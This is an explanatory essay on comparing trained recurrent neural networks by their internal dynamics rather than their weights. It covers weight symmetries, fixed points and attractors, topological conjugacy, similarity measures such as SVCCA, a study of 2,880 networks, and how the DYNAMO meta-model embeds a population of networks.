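# Comparing trained neural networks by their dynamics rather than their weights

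## Why different weights can carry out the same computation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives from other units and passes on a result. The network's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the network performs a task well, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative. Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end with different weights, even if the task, data and wiring are the same. Researchers therefore can't subtract one list of weights from the other to find out whether both networks use the same method.

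The problem matters to machine learning researchers and to neuroscientists, who use trained networks as models of brain circuits and need to know which features of a model come from the task and which from accidents of design. One approach is to compare how the networks' internal activity changes from moment to moment. It borrows its vocabulary from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a state changes under a fixed rule. *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (Cotler, Tai et al., 2023) applies this approach to whole populations of networks. Its algorithm, DYNAMO, gives each network a short vector of numbers, and networks with similar internal activity receive nearby vectors.

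### Relabelling the units of a recurrent network

A recurrent network (RNN) reads its inputs one at a time, for instance the words of a review, and carries a vector of internal activity from each step to the next. This vector, with one number per unit, is the hidden state h. Two functions define the network:

h(t+1) = F(x(t), h(t)),  y(t) = G(h(t)).

Here x(t) is the input at step t, F is the update rule, which stays the same at every step, and G turns the hidden state into the output y. The word "dynamics" refers to the rule by which the hidden state moves, as distinct from the set of points it happens to visit. In the simplest recurrent network, which Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, write out in much the same form, the rule is

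h(t+1) = σ(W h(t) + U x(t) + b),  y(t) = R h(t),

where W holds the recurrent weights, U the input weights, b a constant offset for each unit and R the readout weights. The function σ bends each unit's total separately. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

Nothing in this definition depends on which unit comes first. Swap the two units of a two-unit network and the recurrent matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) becomes one with rows (d, c) and (b, a). The entries have moved, so a comparison of the matrices position by position would report a difference, but the network is the same one with its units renumbered. For any number of units, let P be the matrix that carries out the reordering. The reordered network has weights PWPᵀ, PU, Pb and RPᵀ. Start it from P h(0), and its next state is

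σ(PWPᵀP h + PU x + P b) = σ(P(W h + U x + b)) = P σ(W h + U x + b).

The first equality holds because PᵀP is the identity. The second holds because σ applies the same function to every unit, so reordering the units before or after applying σ gives the same result. The new hidden state is therefore the old one reordered, at this step and every later one. The readout undoes the reordering, since RPᵀP h = R h. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proves this for stacks of several recurrent layers. A network with n units has n! such orderings. For the 256-unit recurrent networks that Cotler and colleagues studied, n! has 507 digits.

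Reordering units is one kind of reparameterisation, a change of weights or internal coordinates that leaves the computation unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the others in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With tanh units, we can flip the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). With ReLU units, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. In a linear network, which has no σ, we can mix the units with any invertible matrix M: W becomes MWM⁻¹, U becomes MU and R becomes RM⁻¹.

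The same argument works for any invertible change of state coordinates, curved ones included. Let Φ send each state h to a new label k = Φ(h), and define

F′(x, k) = Φ(F(x, Φ⁻¹(k))),  G′(k) = G(Φ⁻¹(k)).

The new rule translates the label back, applies the old rule and translates the result forward again, so the outputs cannot change. The rule itself may take a different form, though. Mixing the units of a tanh network with an arbitrary matrix still gives a dynamical system, but in general no choice of weights in a tanh network will reproduce it.

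Exact reparameterisation of the weights accounts for only some of the cases in which different weights carry out the same computation. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under stated conditions, tanh networks computing the same function differ only by reordering and sign flips, with a similar completeness result for recurrent tanh networks. But two separately trained networks agree only roughly, on the sort of input the task supplies, so no reordering of units will turn one exactly into the other. Training also doesn't give them shared coordinates, an obstacle that Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) stress in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*. A useful comparison has to allow for more than reordering and tolerate approximate matches.

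### Three one-unit networks

Different weights can carry out the same computation even in a linear network with a single unit. Such a network has three weights, w, u and r, and follows h(t+1) = w h(t) + u x(t) and y(t) = r h(t), starting from h = 0.

| Network | Recurrent w | Input u | Readout r | Distance from A in weights | Output after 50 inputs of 1 | Output after 50 further inputs of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
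| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 0.05 |

A is an integrator: it keeps a running total of its inputs. B is the same integrator in other units of measurement. Its hidden state is always twice A's, and the readout halves it again. The distance of 1.12 between them is the square root of 0² + 1² + 0.5², and it reflects nothing about what they compute. An integrator with weights (1, 1000, 0.001) would lie about 999 away from A and still give identical outputs. (The average of A's and B's weights, by contrast, is an integrator that outputs 56.25 where both originals output 50.)

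C's weights are eleven times closer to A's than B's are, but C carries out a different computation. At each step it keeps nine tenths of its total before adding the new input, so after 50 inputs of 1 its total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁹ = 10(1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or about 9.95. After 50 more steps with no input, almost nothing remains. The difference would be hard to see in a short test, since after three inputs of 1, A outputs 3 and C outputs 2.71.

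The step from A to B is a case of a general rule that Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Synaptic balancing* for recurrent networks with linear or ReLU units. Multiplying each unit's inputs by a constant and dividing its outputs by the same constant preserves the map from input sequences to output sequences, and changes the hidden activity only by a constant factor per unit. This equivalence holds when there is no noise. In the paper's example, two two-unit networks related in this way produced identical outputs until noise entered the hidden units, after which they behaved differently. Similarly, a disturbance of size 1 in the hidden state shifts A's output by 1 but B's by only 0.5, so a biologist who cares about robustness may have good reason to distinguish A from B.

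### Fixed points, stability and attractors

The difference between A and C is easiest to see when the input is zero. A leaves every state unchanged, while C shrinks every state except zero towards zero. A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the update rule leaves unchanged under some constant input x*, so that F(x*, h*) = h*. Fixed points depend on the input. Under a constant input of 1, C has its fixed point at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, which is why its output levels off just below 10. A has no fixed point under the same input.

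Near a fixed point, a small nudge δ to the state evolves approximately as δ(t+1) = J δ(t), where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives how strongly a small change in unit j affects unit i one step later. The eigenvectors of J are the directions that J only stretches or shrinks, each by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. A nudge along an eigenvector dies away if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. If λ is complex, the nudge also rotates. When λ is very close to 1, the nudge persists, which gives the network a memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) converts each eigenvalue into a lifetime in steps, τ = |1/log|λ||. This lifetime is about 9.5 steps for C, whose only eigenvalue is its recurrent weight of 0.9, and infinite for A.

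A fixed point whose eigenvalues are all below 1 in size is stable and is called a point attractor, and a network that starts nearby will settle there. At a saddle, small displacements shrink in some directions and grow in others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced the standard method for finding these points in trained networks. They minimised the squared speed of the hidden state, repeating the search from many states that the network visits during its task. Running the network until it settles would find the attractors but never the saddles. The search also finds slow points, where the state moves so little that the linear approximation still works.

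Sussillo and Barak's main example was a 1,000-unit network with three input channels, each sending an occasional pulse of +1 or −1, and three outputs, each of which had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own channel. The search returned 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three remembered signs. Others were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between the memories. They then tested what one of these saddles did by increasing the strength of a pulse in small steps. Stronger pulses brought the network's path closer to the saddle, until the pulse was strong enough to move the network to the other memory. This experiment is more informative than the map of points alone because it links a particular point to a particular behaviour.

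Some tasks require storing a quantity that can take any value, which isolated attractors can't do. A line attractor can, because it is a line of fixed or nearly fixed points. If the state is pushed off the line, it returns, but if it is moved along the line, it stays at its new position. Adding a second unit that halves its own activity at every step gives network A a line attractor, with an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and 0.5 across it. In trained networks the line is only approximate. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 near-fixed points along a curve in a network that classified Yelp reviews. Positive words pushed the state one way along the curve and negative words pushed it the other way, so its position recorded the balance of opinion so far. The slowest-decaying direction held information for around 1,000 words or word fragments, and the next two held it for around 100.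 The average review was about 175 words long.

A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that a network goes through repeatedly. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies and found an unstable fixed point in the middle of each loop, with two directions in which small deviations grow. The rate at which these deviations rotate around the fixed point closely matched the required frequency, even though the network's state never came near that point.

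### Topological conjugacy

A list of fixed points describes parts of a system. The notion that covers the whole is topological conjugacy. Two update rules, f on a space of states X and g on a space Y, are topologically conjugate if some relabelling Φ from X to Y satisfies

Φ(f(h)) = g(Φ(h)) for every state h,

where Φ is continuous, has an inverse, and the inverse is continuous too. Stepping and then relabelling must give the same result as relabelling and then stepping. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, describe this as the formal version of the intuition behind "same computation". For networks A and B the relabelling is Φ(h) = 2h. If A receives x, its state moves to h + x, which relabels to 2h + 2x, and that is exactly where B goes from 2h.

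A conjugacy Φ maps fixed points of f to fixed points of g, because if f(h*) = h*, then g(Φ(h*)) = Φ(f(h*)) = Φ(h*). With no input, A has infinitely many fixed points and C has one, so A and C are not conjugate.

Godara and colleagues require only that Φ pair the states one to one. The definition that Cotler and colleagues use also requires Φ to be continuous in both directions. For example, Φ(h) = 1/h, with Φ(0) = 0, pairs the real numbers one to one and turns C's rule from "multiply by 0.9" into "multiply by about 1.11". Without the continuity condition, a network whose state shrinks toward zero would therefore count as equivalent to one whose state grows without bound. The condition excludes this Φ because it is discontinuous at zero.

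Even when Φ and its inverse must be continuous, conjugate networks can lose their memory at different rates. Cubing, Φ(h) = h³, is continuous and so is its inverse, and it turns multiplication by 0.9 into multiplication by 0.729. The two rules are therefore conjugate, though the second loses its memory three times as fast. This difference in rates is no longer possible once the networks receive inputs, because a single Φ then has to work for every input. If the second network adds a multiple of x to its state, as C does, setting h = 0 in the conjugacy equation forces Φ to be a straight-line function, and no straight-line function converts 0.9 into 0.729. So whether two networks count as conjugate can depend on whether the comparison includes inputs. Topological equivalence, a related term for systems in continuous time, lets one system run through its paths at a different pace from the other.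 Conjugacy, as *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) defines it, requires the same timing.

For real networks nobody knows Φ in advance, and the possible relabellings are endless. Most researchers have therefore compared something easier to measure.

### Comparing shapes

When two networks receive the same inputs, each network's hidden states form a cloud of points. Representational geometry is the shape of that cloud. One way to describe it is a table of the inner products between the hidden states for every pair of inputs. An inner product is large when both states are long and point the same way. Rotating the whole cloud leaves the table unchanged. Procrustes distance compares the two clouds directly, by measuring the mismatch that remains after one is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible.

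Hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, so most methods begin by discarding some. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The states can then be plotted along only the first few directions, and the share of the total variation that lies along those directions shows how much the plot preserves.

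*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). PCA first reduces each network's activity to the components that explain about 95% of its variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds linear combinations of one network's components that correlate as strongly as possible with linear combinations of the other's. The resulting correlations lie between 0 and 1, and the distance between the networks is one minus their average. A related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), weights components by their variance instead of discarding those with little variance.

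For the one-unit networks, SVCCA amounts to an ordinary correlation. It correctly rates A and B as identical, but it can also rate A and C as nearly identical, even though A is an integrator and C loses a tenth of its total at every step. Given five inputs of 1, A's hidden states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and C's are 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10, which correlate at 0.998. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues used a more elaborate case of this problem to test their own method, dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). They took three noisy networks, one with a pair of stable points, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point, and optimised the inputs to the second and third until their average paths were indistinguishable from those of the first. Comparing the average shapes would therefore not have revealed that the three mechanisms were different.

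The opposite error is as easy to produce, by giving A an extra unit that responds strongly to the input but has a readout weight of zero. The outputs do not change, yet the new unit can dominate the shape of the cloud. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect in networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence. The table of inner products is a sum of one term per unit, including units the readout does not use. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and then added, duplicated and rescaled units in ways that preserved the function exactly. Some pairs of networks with identical functions ended up with nearly uncorrelated tables, and some pairs with different functions had highly correlated ones.

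How often ordinary training produces such extremes is a separate question. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function leaves only one possible geometry. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which pushes networks toward that solution but doesn't guarantee that they reach it. Geometry is still useful evidence, but it can't support conclusions about mechanism without other evidence.

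With any distance measure, comparing every pair of networks in a large population produces thousands of distances, too many to read in a table. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) plots each network as a point on a plane so that the distances between points match those in the table as closely as possible. Only the distances between points matter, so the axes have no meaning and the plot can be rotated without losing information.

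### Same outputs, same dynamics, same algorithm

Saying that two networks "do the same thing" can mean different things. The weakest claim is that their outputs agree, usually on a finite set of test inputs. A stronger claim is that their dynamics agree, meaning that some relabelling of states turns one update rule into the other. Matching dynamics guarantee equal outputs only if the readouts also correspond. For example, changing A's readout weight to −1 flips the sign of every output but leaves the dynamics unchanged.

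Most researchers are interested in the claim that the networks follow the same algorithm, but "same algorithm" has no agreed definition. Godara and colleagues treat two networks' computations as the same when their dynamics are conjugate. Cotler and colleagues write of "high-level computational processes" and judge them by how closely hidden states and outputs match. Suppose a network keeps one total of its positive inputs and another of the sizes of its negative inputs, and subtracts the second from the first at the readout. Its outputs equal A's on every possible input, but its dynamics differ. With the input off, it has a plane of fixed points where A has a line, and no continuous relabelling with a continuous inverse turns a plane into a line. Readers may disagree about whether this is a different algorithm or the same one with extra bookkeeping, but it is different if sameness requires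 conjugacy.

Mathematics therefore doesn't settle how often the three claims hold together in trained networks. Networks that score equally on a task might nearly always share their dynamics, or they might fall into several groups with different dynamics. Networks with similar dynamics might also respond similarly to unfamiliar inputs, or they might respond similarly only to inputs like their training data. Studies that compare trained networks by their dynamics test these links.

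## Fixed points compared across 2,880 recurrent networks

In *Universality and individuality*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks to learn which features of a network's internal activity depend on its design and which appear in every design. If every network that performs a task develops a feature, finding that feature in a brain circuit reveals little about the circuit's wiring. A feature that varies with design could help distinguish one kind of circuit from another.

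### The networks and the tasks

The networks came in four architectures. The vanilla network has the basic update rule, which applies σ to a weighted sum of the old state and the input. The other three add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step to control how much of its old state it keeps. In the update-gate network (UGRNN), each unit follows

h(t+1) = g h(t) + (1 − g) c,

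where g is the gate and c is the value that a vanilla unit would take. At g = 1 the unit holds its old value, and at g = 0 it behaves like a vanilla unit. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has a second gate, which controls how much of the old state enters c. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has three gates and carries two vectors from step to step.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues combined these four architectures with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which made 96 configurations. For each one, they tuned training settings such as the learning rate, then trained 30 networks from different random seeds.

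Sussillo and Barak's 3-bit memory task, also called the 3-bit flip-flop, required the network to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. Trials lasted 100 steps, and pulses arrived with a probability of 5% per step. In the sine-wave task, the network received a constant number between 0 and 1 and had to produce a sine wave whose frequency rose with that number and was five times as high at 1 as at 0. In context-dependent integration, the network received two noisy streams of numbers for 30 steps, together with a constant cue that marked one stream as relevant. It had to report the running total of that stream.

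### Turning a network into a graph

A hand-built network for the 3-bit task shows roughly what a search for fixed points should find. One unit can follow the rule h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t)). With no input, it has fixed points at 0, 0.957 and −0.957. Near 0 the rule doubles any small displacement, so that point is unstable. Near the other two, a displacement shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, so both are stable and the unit can remember one bit. A pulse of −1 moves the unit from 0.957 to about −0.80, past the unstable point, and it then settles at −0.957.

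Three such units in parallel perform the whole task. Each has three fixed points, so the network has 3³ = 27, arranged in a cube.

| Position on the cube | Number of fixed points | Unstable directions | Where runs that start nearby end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 8 | 0 | The same corner |
| Middle of an edge | 12 | 1 | Two corners, half of the runs at each |
| Centre of a face | 6 | 2 | Four corners, a quarter at each |
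| Centre of the cube | 1 | 3 | Eight corners, an eighth at each |

The units of a trained network mix the three bits, so nobody can read the fixed points off the weights. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the pulses to zero, searched for fixed points by optimisation, as Sussillo and Barak had done, and counted the unstable directions at each one. They then started the network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The share of runs that went from point i to point j became the weight of an arrow from i to j. These arrows form a directed graph, which can also be written as a matrix with one row and one column per fixed point. A stable point has a single arrow, leading back to itself. Every unstable point had at least two arrows, leading to nearby stable points.

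Comparing two of these matrices requires knowing which fixed point in one network corresponds to which in the other. Matching the nodes of two arbitrary graphs is hard, but these networks all learned to produce the same outputs, so the researchers sorted each network's fixed points by the outputs the readout gives for them. The distance between two networks is the Euclidean distance between their matrices, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. If the runs from one saddle split 50–50 in one network and 70–30 in another, and all other entries agree, the distance is 0.28.

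This distance does not measure where the points lie, how fast the network approaches them or what the pulses do. If we raise the recurrent weight in the hand-built network from 2 to 3, the stable values move to ±0.995 and the graph stays the same. But an opposing pulse must now exceed 0.995 to flip a stored bit, up from 0.64. Networks with identical graphs can therefore differ in whether they respond to a slightly weak input.

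Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, had already built a graph that includes the inputs. They extracted it from the path of a network performing a two-bit version of the task. Each arrow marks a switch between stable points that a large enough push can cause, and they estimated how large the push has to be. They noticed that the network moved into extra dimensions only occasionally, when it switched memories, so a method that keeps only the directions of greatest variance, as SVCCA does, may discard the activity that carries out the switch.

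### Eight stable points in every architecture

A representative trained network had eight stable fixed points and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions, much like the hand-built cube. In all four architectures, the paths between memories roughly traced a cube. Other groups have found the same eight points. In *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023), every network that learned the task to a low error used eight stable points, even with as few as six units. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) shows four trained networks whose cubes are oriented differently, a difference that a comparison of dynamics ought to ignore.

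The saddles are less regular than the corners. Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit network had 16 saddles with a single unstable direction, more than the 12 edges of a cube, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The network also had two fixed points with four unstable directions each, which served no obvious purpose.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks using two sets of MDS maps, one made from SVCCA distances and one from distances between fixed-point graphs. In the SVCCA maps, tanh networks clustered by architecture, and vanilla networks clustered by activation function. CKA gave similar clusters. The clusters largely disappeared in the maps made from fixed-point graphs.

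The graphs don't group by architecture, so a network's architecture is a poor guide to its graph. The graphs could still differ from one random seed to the next, a kind of variation that researchers later measured across 3,400 networks. A referee for NeurIPS, the conference where Maheswaranathan and colleagues presented the work, objected that the evidence was only visual and asked for a summary number. The contrast between the maps also comes partly from how much information each measure discards. A graph with a few dozen nodes can differ in fewer ways than a cloud of hidden states in 256 dimensions, so some loss of grouping was to be expected.

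### Sine waves and integration

On the sine-wave task, SVCCA again separated the architectures, but the fixed-point comparison did not. The researchers left out the ReLU version of the LSTM, which accounted for 12 of the 96 configurations, because it failed to train well on this task. As in Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, each input frequency had one unstable fixed point in the middle of its loop, with a rate of rotation close to the required frequency. The small mismatches differed consistently between architectures.

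I would put less weight on this agreement than on the 3-bit result.

The referee argued that the key feature of the sine-wave task is the loop itself, which the fixed-point comparison leaves out. The referee also noted that if every condition in the integration task has exactly one fixed point, the task's setup will probably give all networks the same graph. This objection applies just as strongly to the sine-wave task, because every closed loop in a continuous two-dimensional flow must surround a fixed point, and the networks' oscillations were close to two-dimensional.

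The integration task was the clearest exception to universality. All the architectures developed an approximate line attractor for each context, but the networks' fixed-point graphs still clustered by activation function, though not strongly by architecture. For this task, the researchers built the graphs by joining each fixed point to its nearest neighbours along the line, whereas for the 3-bit task they recorded where runs ended. The clustering may therefore partly reflect how the points were spaced. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, later found a similar split on a related decision task and traced it to different circuits.

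Gated networks also spread the running total over more dimensions. Near a fixed point, the response to a small input splits into modes, one for each eigenvalue of the Jacobian. Each mode picks up the input along one direction and stores it along another. Vanilla networks integrated with a single mode whose eigenvalue was about 1, whereas gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested how many of these modes mattered by deleting them one at a time, smallest eigenvalues first, and checking how well the rest could integrate an input of size 1. The vanilla networks needed one mode and the gated networks needed several.

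Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard this as essentially the same strategy in more dimensions. Under conjugacy, the networks could count as different, because several eigenvalues of exactly 1 would allow a plane or a larger space of fixed points where the vanilla network has a line. The task itself can hardly show whether the eigenvalues are exactly 1. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 74% of its contents over a 30-step trial, enough to contribute to the total, although it would lose nearly everything over 500 steps.

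### Trained networks that resemble untrained ones

The SVCCA maps might have reflected real differences in how the architectures compute. To test how closely SVCCA tracks computation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the integration task's inputs to vanilla networks trained on the task and to untrained ones. In one set of four networks, the trained tanh network correlated more strongly with both untrained networks, one tanh and one ReLU, than with the trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks.

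An untrained network can't integrate the cued stream, so a high SVCCA score here can't mean that two networks perform the same computation. A likely explanation is that any network driven by these inputs carries traces of them in its hidden state, in a form that depends on the activation function. Tolmachev and Engel found that networks with different activation functions already differ in their representations before training, and that training increases the difference.

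The demonstration covers one architecture and one task, but *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem on a different task. Its reference networks learned a compound task that required remembering which of two stimuli was stronger and then choosing the weaker. Other networks had been trained on all, some or none of the component skills. Networks trained on more of these skills should have resembled the reference networks more closely, and untrained networks should have resembled them least. Neither CKA nor Procrustes distance recovered that order. Guilhot and colleagues compared only networks with matching design settings, citing the 2019 study's finding that these settings can strongly affect the dynamics.

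### Simple tasks and discarded networks

Another NeurIPS referee suspected that each task had only one possible solution, which would make the agreement between fixed-point graphs "somewhat trivial". Later work found other solutions to the 3-bit task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), Qian and Pehlevan trained networks that hold the three bits without stable fixed points. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), Huang, Ostrow and colleagues made the eight fixed points of a trained network disappear while its outputs stayed nearly the same. Since the task doesn't require the eight points, their recurrence across architectures is a nontrivial finding about the solutions that ordinary training reaches.

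The 2019 finding by Maheswaranathan and colleagues is narrower than later accounts suggest. They wrote of "hints of universality", and their graphs record too little of the dynamics to establish that networks are dynamically equivalent. Al Mubasher and Awad nonetheless cite the study as showing that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions.

The comparison also excluded some of the networks most likely to differ from the rest. Two matrices need the same number of rows to be subtracted, so the researchers discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. This removed less than 10% of the networks. Some of them may have had a different number only because the search missed a saddle, but others may have solved the task in another way, and the maps can't distinguish these cases. Maheswaranathan and colleagues called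 the need for equal numbers of fixed points the one major limitation of their analysis.

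## How DYNAMO trains one network to imitate a population

DYNAMO can compare networks with different numbers of fixed points because it doesn't use fixed points. Cotler and colleagues train one additional network, the meta-model, to reproduce the hidden states and outputs of every network in a population (the base models). The meta-model has a single set of weights, so it needs an extra input, the model embedding θ, to determine which base model it imitates. This embedding is a short vector that training adjusts separately for each base model. After training, researchers can plot these vectors to see which base models lie close together.

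### The loss

Number the base models from 1 to N. Base model n has its own update rule and readout:

h_n(t+1) = F_n(x(t), h_n(t)),  y_n(t) = G_n(h_n(t)).

The meta-model has a hidden state m, and it receives θ_n at every step along with the ordinary input:

m(t+1) = F̃(θ_n, x(t), m(t)),  ỹ(t) = G̃(m(t)).

F̃ and G̃ have no subscript because they are the same for the whole population. The meta-model's hidden states have their own coordinates and often a different number of units, so each base model also gets a state map V_n, a learned function that translates the meta-model's hidden states into that base model's. Two losses measure how good the imitation is:

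L_hidden(n) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖V_n(m(t)) − h_n(t)‖²

L_output(n) = (1/T) Σₜ d(ỹ(t), y_n(t))

Here T is the number of steps and d is any suitable measure of the distance between two outputs. The total loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ E[L_hidden(n) + λ L_output(n)],

where E is an average over inputs from the dataset for base model n. The number λ sets how much the outputs count. Cotler and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main plots of recurrent networks and λ = 0 when they wanted to compare hidden states alone.

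The base models' weights stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts the meta-model's weights, the embeddings and the state maps, all at the same time.

### Fitting three integrators by hand

The three one-unit networks from the start can be fitted by hand. A keeps a running total, B keeps the same total at twice the scale, and C loses a tenth of its total at each step. Suppose the meta-model is m(t+1) = θ m(t) + x(t), with output ỹ = m, and the inputs are 1, 1 and 0.

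| Base model | θ | State map | Meta-model's states | States after V | Base model's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | V(m) = m | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
| B | 1 | V(m) = 2m | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| C | 0.9 | V(m) = m | 1, 1.9, 1.71 | 1, 1.9, 1.71 | 1, 1.9, 1.71 |

Both losses are zero in every row. A and B have the same embedding and C has a different one, even though A's weights are close to C's and far from B's.

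Training would have to find the value 0.9 by trial and correction. Suppose C's embedding starts at 1, its state map is V(m) = m, and λ = 1. One training step then goes as follows.

1. Run C on the inputs and record its hidden states, 1, 1.9 and 1.71. Its outputs are the same numbers.
2. Run the meta-model on the same inputs with θ = 1, which gives 1, 2 and 2.
3. Apply V and compare. The errors are 0, 0.1 and 0.29, so the hidden-state loss is (0 + 0.01 + 0.0841)/3, or about 0.031. With squared error for d, the output loss is the same, and the total is 0.063.
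4. Work out how the total changes with θ. The meta-model's second state is θ + 1 and its third is θ² + θ, so at θ = 1 they rise by 1 and 3 for each unit increase in θ. The slope of the total loss is therefore 2 × (2/3)(0.1 × 1 + 0.29 × 3), or about 1.29.
5. Move θ against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, θ falls from 1 to 0.935, and the total loss falls to 0.008.

A real step would adjust V and the meta-model's weights in the same way, using a batch of 128 input sequences for recurrent networks.

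The example also shows how much the result depends on the inputs. If C's embedding is fixed at A's value of 1 and only V is refitted, the best map for the inputs 1, 1, 0 is V(m) = 0.913m, which leaves only about 0.4% of C's mean squared activity unexplained. An error that small would hardly push training towards a separate embedding for C. For 50 inputs of 1 followed by 50 of 0, the best map leaves 61% unexplained. Refitting V with a borrowed embedding is a useful check in general, because the rise in the loss has a clear meaning, whereas the distance between two embeddings depends on how the meta-model happens to use θ. For example, if the meta-model were m(t+1) = θ³m(t) + x(t), C's embedding would be 0.965 instead of 0.9.

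### Why the state maps start from the meta-model

If DYNAMO instead translated every base model into the meta-model's coordinates, the hidden-state loss would be the squared distance between m(t) and U_n(h_n(t)), for some learned map U_n. Training could then make this loss zero by setting m and U_n to zero everywhere, for every base model and every θ.

Adding the output loss keeps the hidden states from collapsing completely, since the readout needs a signal, but they can still shrink. For example, the meta-model m(t+1) = θ m(t) + 0.001 x(t), with output 1000m, produces the same outputs as before. Its hidden states are a thousand times smaller, so the hidden-state loss is a million times smaller and has almost no influence on training.

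V_n maps from the meta-model to the base model, so the targets are the base model's recorded states, which training can't change. If V_n is set to zero, the error is as large as those states.

This direction also means the meta-model has to account for everything in a base model's hidden state, including activity that never affects the output. If we give A an extra unit with a readout weight of zero, the hidden-state loss rises unless the meta-model reproduces that unit's activity. A network with such units may therefore get a different embedding from one without them.

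### How sixteen numbers can change the dynamics

For recurrent base models, Cotler and colleagues use a GRU with 512 hidden units as the meta-model, twice as many as each base model has. The embedding has 16 dimensions by default, and 32 in an experiment with more base models. At every step, the meta-model receives a single vector that joins θ to the 256 numbers representing the current word. This adds a constant that depends on θ to the summed input of every unit and gate.

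In a linear network, such a constant could not turn an integrator into a leaky one. If m(t+1) = w m(t) + x(t) + uθ, then θ moves the fixed point, but the network keeps the same fraction w of its state for every θ. The hand-fitted meta-model avoided this limit by multiplying its state by θ. A GRU can do something similar because its gates multiply the hidden state. A gate turns its total z into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a unit keeps 90% of its old value when the total is 2.2 and 99.9% when it is 6.9. Adding a constant to the gate's total therefore changes how fast the unit's old value decays. Even without gates, a constant changes how a tanh unit responds, because the slope of tanh falls from 1 at zero to 0.9 at about 0.33.

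Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* that a wide enough recurrent network with fixed random weights can, with high probability, approximate the paths of any smooth dynamical system over a finite time if we choose only the constant added to each unit. Their proof uses enormous networks and a free constant for every unit. DYNAMO has only 16 free numbers per base model, but it also trains the weights that those numbers act through.

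An alternative is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Vermani, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Dynamical State Space Models for Integrative Neural Data Analysis*, compared the two approaches on simulated recordings from 31 dynamical systems, some of which settle to a fixed point while others oscillate. One model took the embedding as an extra input, as in DYNAMO. In the other, a hypernetwork used the embedding to make a small, structured change to the weights. The extra-input model showed interference between the different dynamics. Both models were also tested on systems they had not trained on. With 16 trials for adapting, forecasts 30 steps ahead reached an r² of 0.74 with the extra input and 0.87 with the hypernetwork, where 1 is a perfect forecast. With eight trials, the scores were 0.77 and 0.78.

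Vermani and colleagues trained both models with their own procedure, so the comparison tests how the embedding enters the network and doesn't show that DYNAMO's embeddings would be worse. But it suggests that feeding in the embedding as an extra input limits the meta-model when a population contains very different dynamics. A poor fit could then reflect the meta-model's design rather than anything unusual about the base model.

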